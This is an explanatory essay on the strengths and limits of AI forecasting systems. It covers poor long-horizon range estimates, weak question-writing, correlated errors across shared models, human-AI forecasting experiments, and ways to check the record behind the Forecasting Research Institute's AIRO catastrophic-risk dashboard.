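A hospital planning for an epidemic needs to know how many patients to expect as well as whether there will be an outbreak. Good yes/no forecasts are weak evidence of skill at forecasting quantities. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models did better on yes/no questions about FreeCiv but gave worse ranges for quantities far in the future. They saw the same problem in real data on Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation, where fast growth can suddenly stop. In a forecast of 1980s Brazilian prices, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median estimate was about seven million times too high.

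Later tests in November, which used a different set of models, complicate this. The more capable models gave better ranges in FreeCiv at every time horizon, and the upper limits were now usually too low. A quantity should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile only 25% of the time, but 150 turns ahead it did so 56% of the time. Since the upper limit can be too high or too low, a planner can't correct it by always moving it in the same direction. Planning for a wider range in both directions is safer.

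### Choosing the question

An accurate forecast can be useless to a decision-maker if it answers the wrong question. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, argues that leading models are poor at writing forecasting questions. He leads the question-writing team at Good Judgment, which says that in its trials AI relied on data that didn't exist, left it unclear how a question would resolve and missed the political context. Bosse and colleagues have since built a system whose questions can nearly always be resolved, so the technical faults may be fixable, but some of its questions were still trivial.

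Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports on a panel where Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about, not with the academic literature. Another speaker, the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem, measures success in a disaster by whether 4,000 or 100,000 people die. Someone in that job needs to know how many lives each response would save, so a forecast of whether the disaster will happen is little help to them.

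Cheap forecasts make it easier to try several versions of a question. Alexander asked FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch took five minutes, cost $8, and gave an answer of 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. Alexander says a team of superforecasters could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. His argument is strong for the many decisions people would otherwise base on a guess, such as whether to donate to a small charity. He expects businesses and political campaigns to use AI forecasts routinely but is less hopeful that the public will listen to them.

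### When there is no market price

Ordinary models forecast much better on ForecastBench when they are given a market price, but many strategic questions have none. Good Judgment's main argument for human judgment concerns questions like these. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told the New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing.

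Hatch's claim is too strong, because people also learn from the past and an AI with a search tool can read today's news. In the summer results that Wilson reported, the best bots nearly matched Metaculus's professionals on questions meant to have no market price to copy. That is decent evidence that the best systems can forecast well without one on questions that resolve within a few months.

There is much less evidence on how well AI systems forecast unusual events or events decades away, and Alexander shares some of Good Judgment's doubts about these forecasts. He asked both AI systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's allies are putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters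 do well. He may be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasts the first time they conflict with his views. An organisation can avoid this problem by deciding, before it sees the answers, which kinds of question it will trust an AI to forecast.

### When everyone asks the same model

FutureSearch and Preseen may use similar underlying models and read the same web pages, so their agreement about colds is less reassuring than it looks. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 34 of 39 bot makers in a Metaculus survey used a frontier model, and only a few companies make those. Getting the same answer from the same model twice is even less reassuring. When Vivalt repeated the requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations, but their average error was about nine times that change.

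Shared errors matter most when many organisations depend on the same advice. Suppose 100 banks each consult an adviser who has a 10% chance of overlooking a financial risk. If the advisers make mistakes independently, the chance that more than 25 banks overlook the risk is less than one in 100,000. If all 100 banks consult the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all overlook it. Each bank's adviser has the same track record in both cases.

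Alexander hopes that hundreds of AI agents betting on every question will bring the error close to the minimum possible. That would work only if the agents make different mistakes. Using models from several developers and giving them different evidence should help. A person's independent estimate can also help, even if that person is slightly less accurate than the model.

### People who forecast with AI help

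An AI assistant can improve people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 991 people. Some could consult a GPT-4 assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and others could consult one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older model that didn't help with forecasting. Both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group.

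Since the deliberately bad assistant also helped, the benefit can't have come only from accurate forecasts. Talking through the question may have made people think harder or consider something new. But the models in this experiment are far out of date, and helping ordinary participants is much easier than improving on today's best AI forecasters.

Harford worries that people who leave forecasting to AI will lose the benefits of working through a forecast themselves, just as someone who has a language model write an essay never has to think the subject through. He cites research by Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He is also uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the AI systems, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future. For instance, a company that sells forecasts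 about a law it opposes could discourage the law's supporters by giving it a low chance of passing.

Good Judgment always keeps people involved in its client work, and Kayyem wants a person to remain responsible for important decisions. Responsibility is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but that person won't necessarily make the AI's forecast more accurate by changing it. An organisation can test this by recording the person's estimate before they see the AI's, then the AI's estimate, then the final one. After 100 or so uncertain questions, it can start to see whether the person's changes help.

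### Checking a claimed record

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that combines several leading models' forecasts of catastrophes. The institute suggests that these forecasts could be an important input to the debate about risk because the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench. Anyone considering acting on the forecasts can check the models' record in four ways.

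A decision-maker should first ask how many of the questions had near-certain answers. About half of the market questions on ForecastBench did, so the headline score overstates how well the models handle uncertainty.

The next check is to compare the forecaster with the best simple baseline. Cassi's leading system had a Brier score of about 0.055 on market questions, which is 78% better than always saying 50%, but only about 29% better than the market's 0.077. The 29% is uncertain, with an interval from 7% to 53%, and is no longer significant after Dominus's correction for the number of entries. AIRO uses its own combination of models, which could do better or worse than Cassi's system.

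Results on uncertain questions alone would be more informative, but ForecastBench's headline scores don't separate them. If Cassi's system only matched the market on the near-certain half of the questions, its lead on the other half would be 0.044, which would be impressive. The institute could show whether it did by publishing separate scores for questions with market prices between 5% and 95%.

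The record also needs to include the same kind of question, and it has almost none. ForecastBench can't show whether a model distinguishes a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe from a 0.1% risk. The indirect evidence is mixed. Models overestimated rare events in simulated worlds, which suggests that AIRO's numbers may be too high, but forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, which could make the numbers too low.

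The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also includes conditional forecasts, in which models estimate how risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. It describes these as a way to study the effects of capabilities and policies. But faster progress might come with more investment and looser rules, which could themselves raise the risk. The difference between the faster and slower forecasts therefore isn't necessarily the amount by which slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

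Whether these weaknesses matter depends on the decision. The institute says that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Suppose AIRO's forecast were 1%. Both forecasts would justify a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%, and neither would justify one that is worthwhile only above 5%. If the threshold were 0.5%, the choice would depend on which forecast is right, and we can't tell that from AIRO's ForecastBench record.
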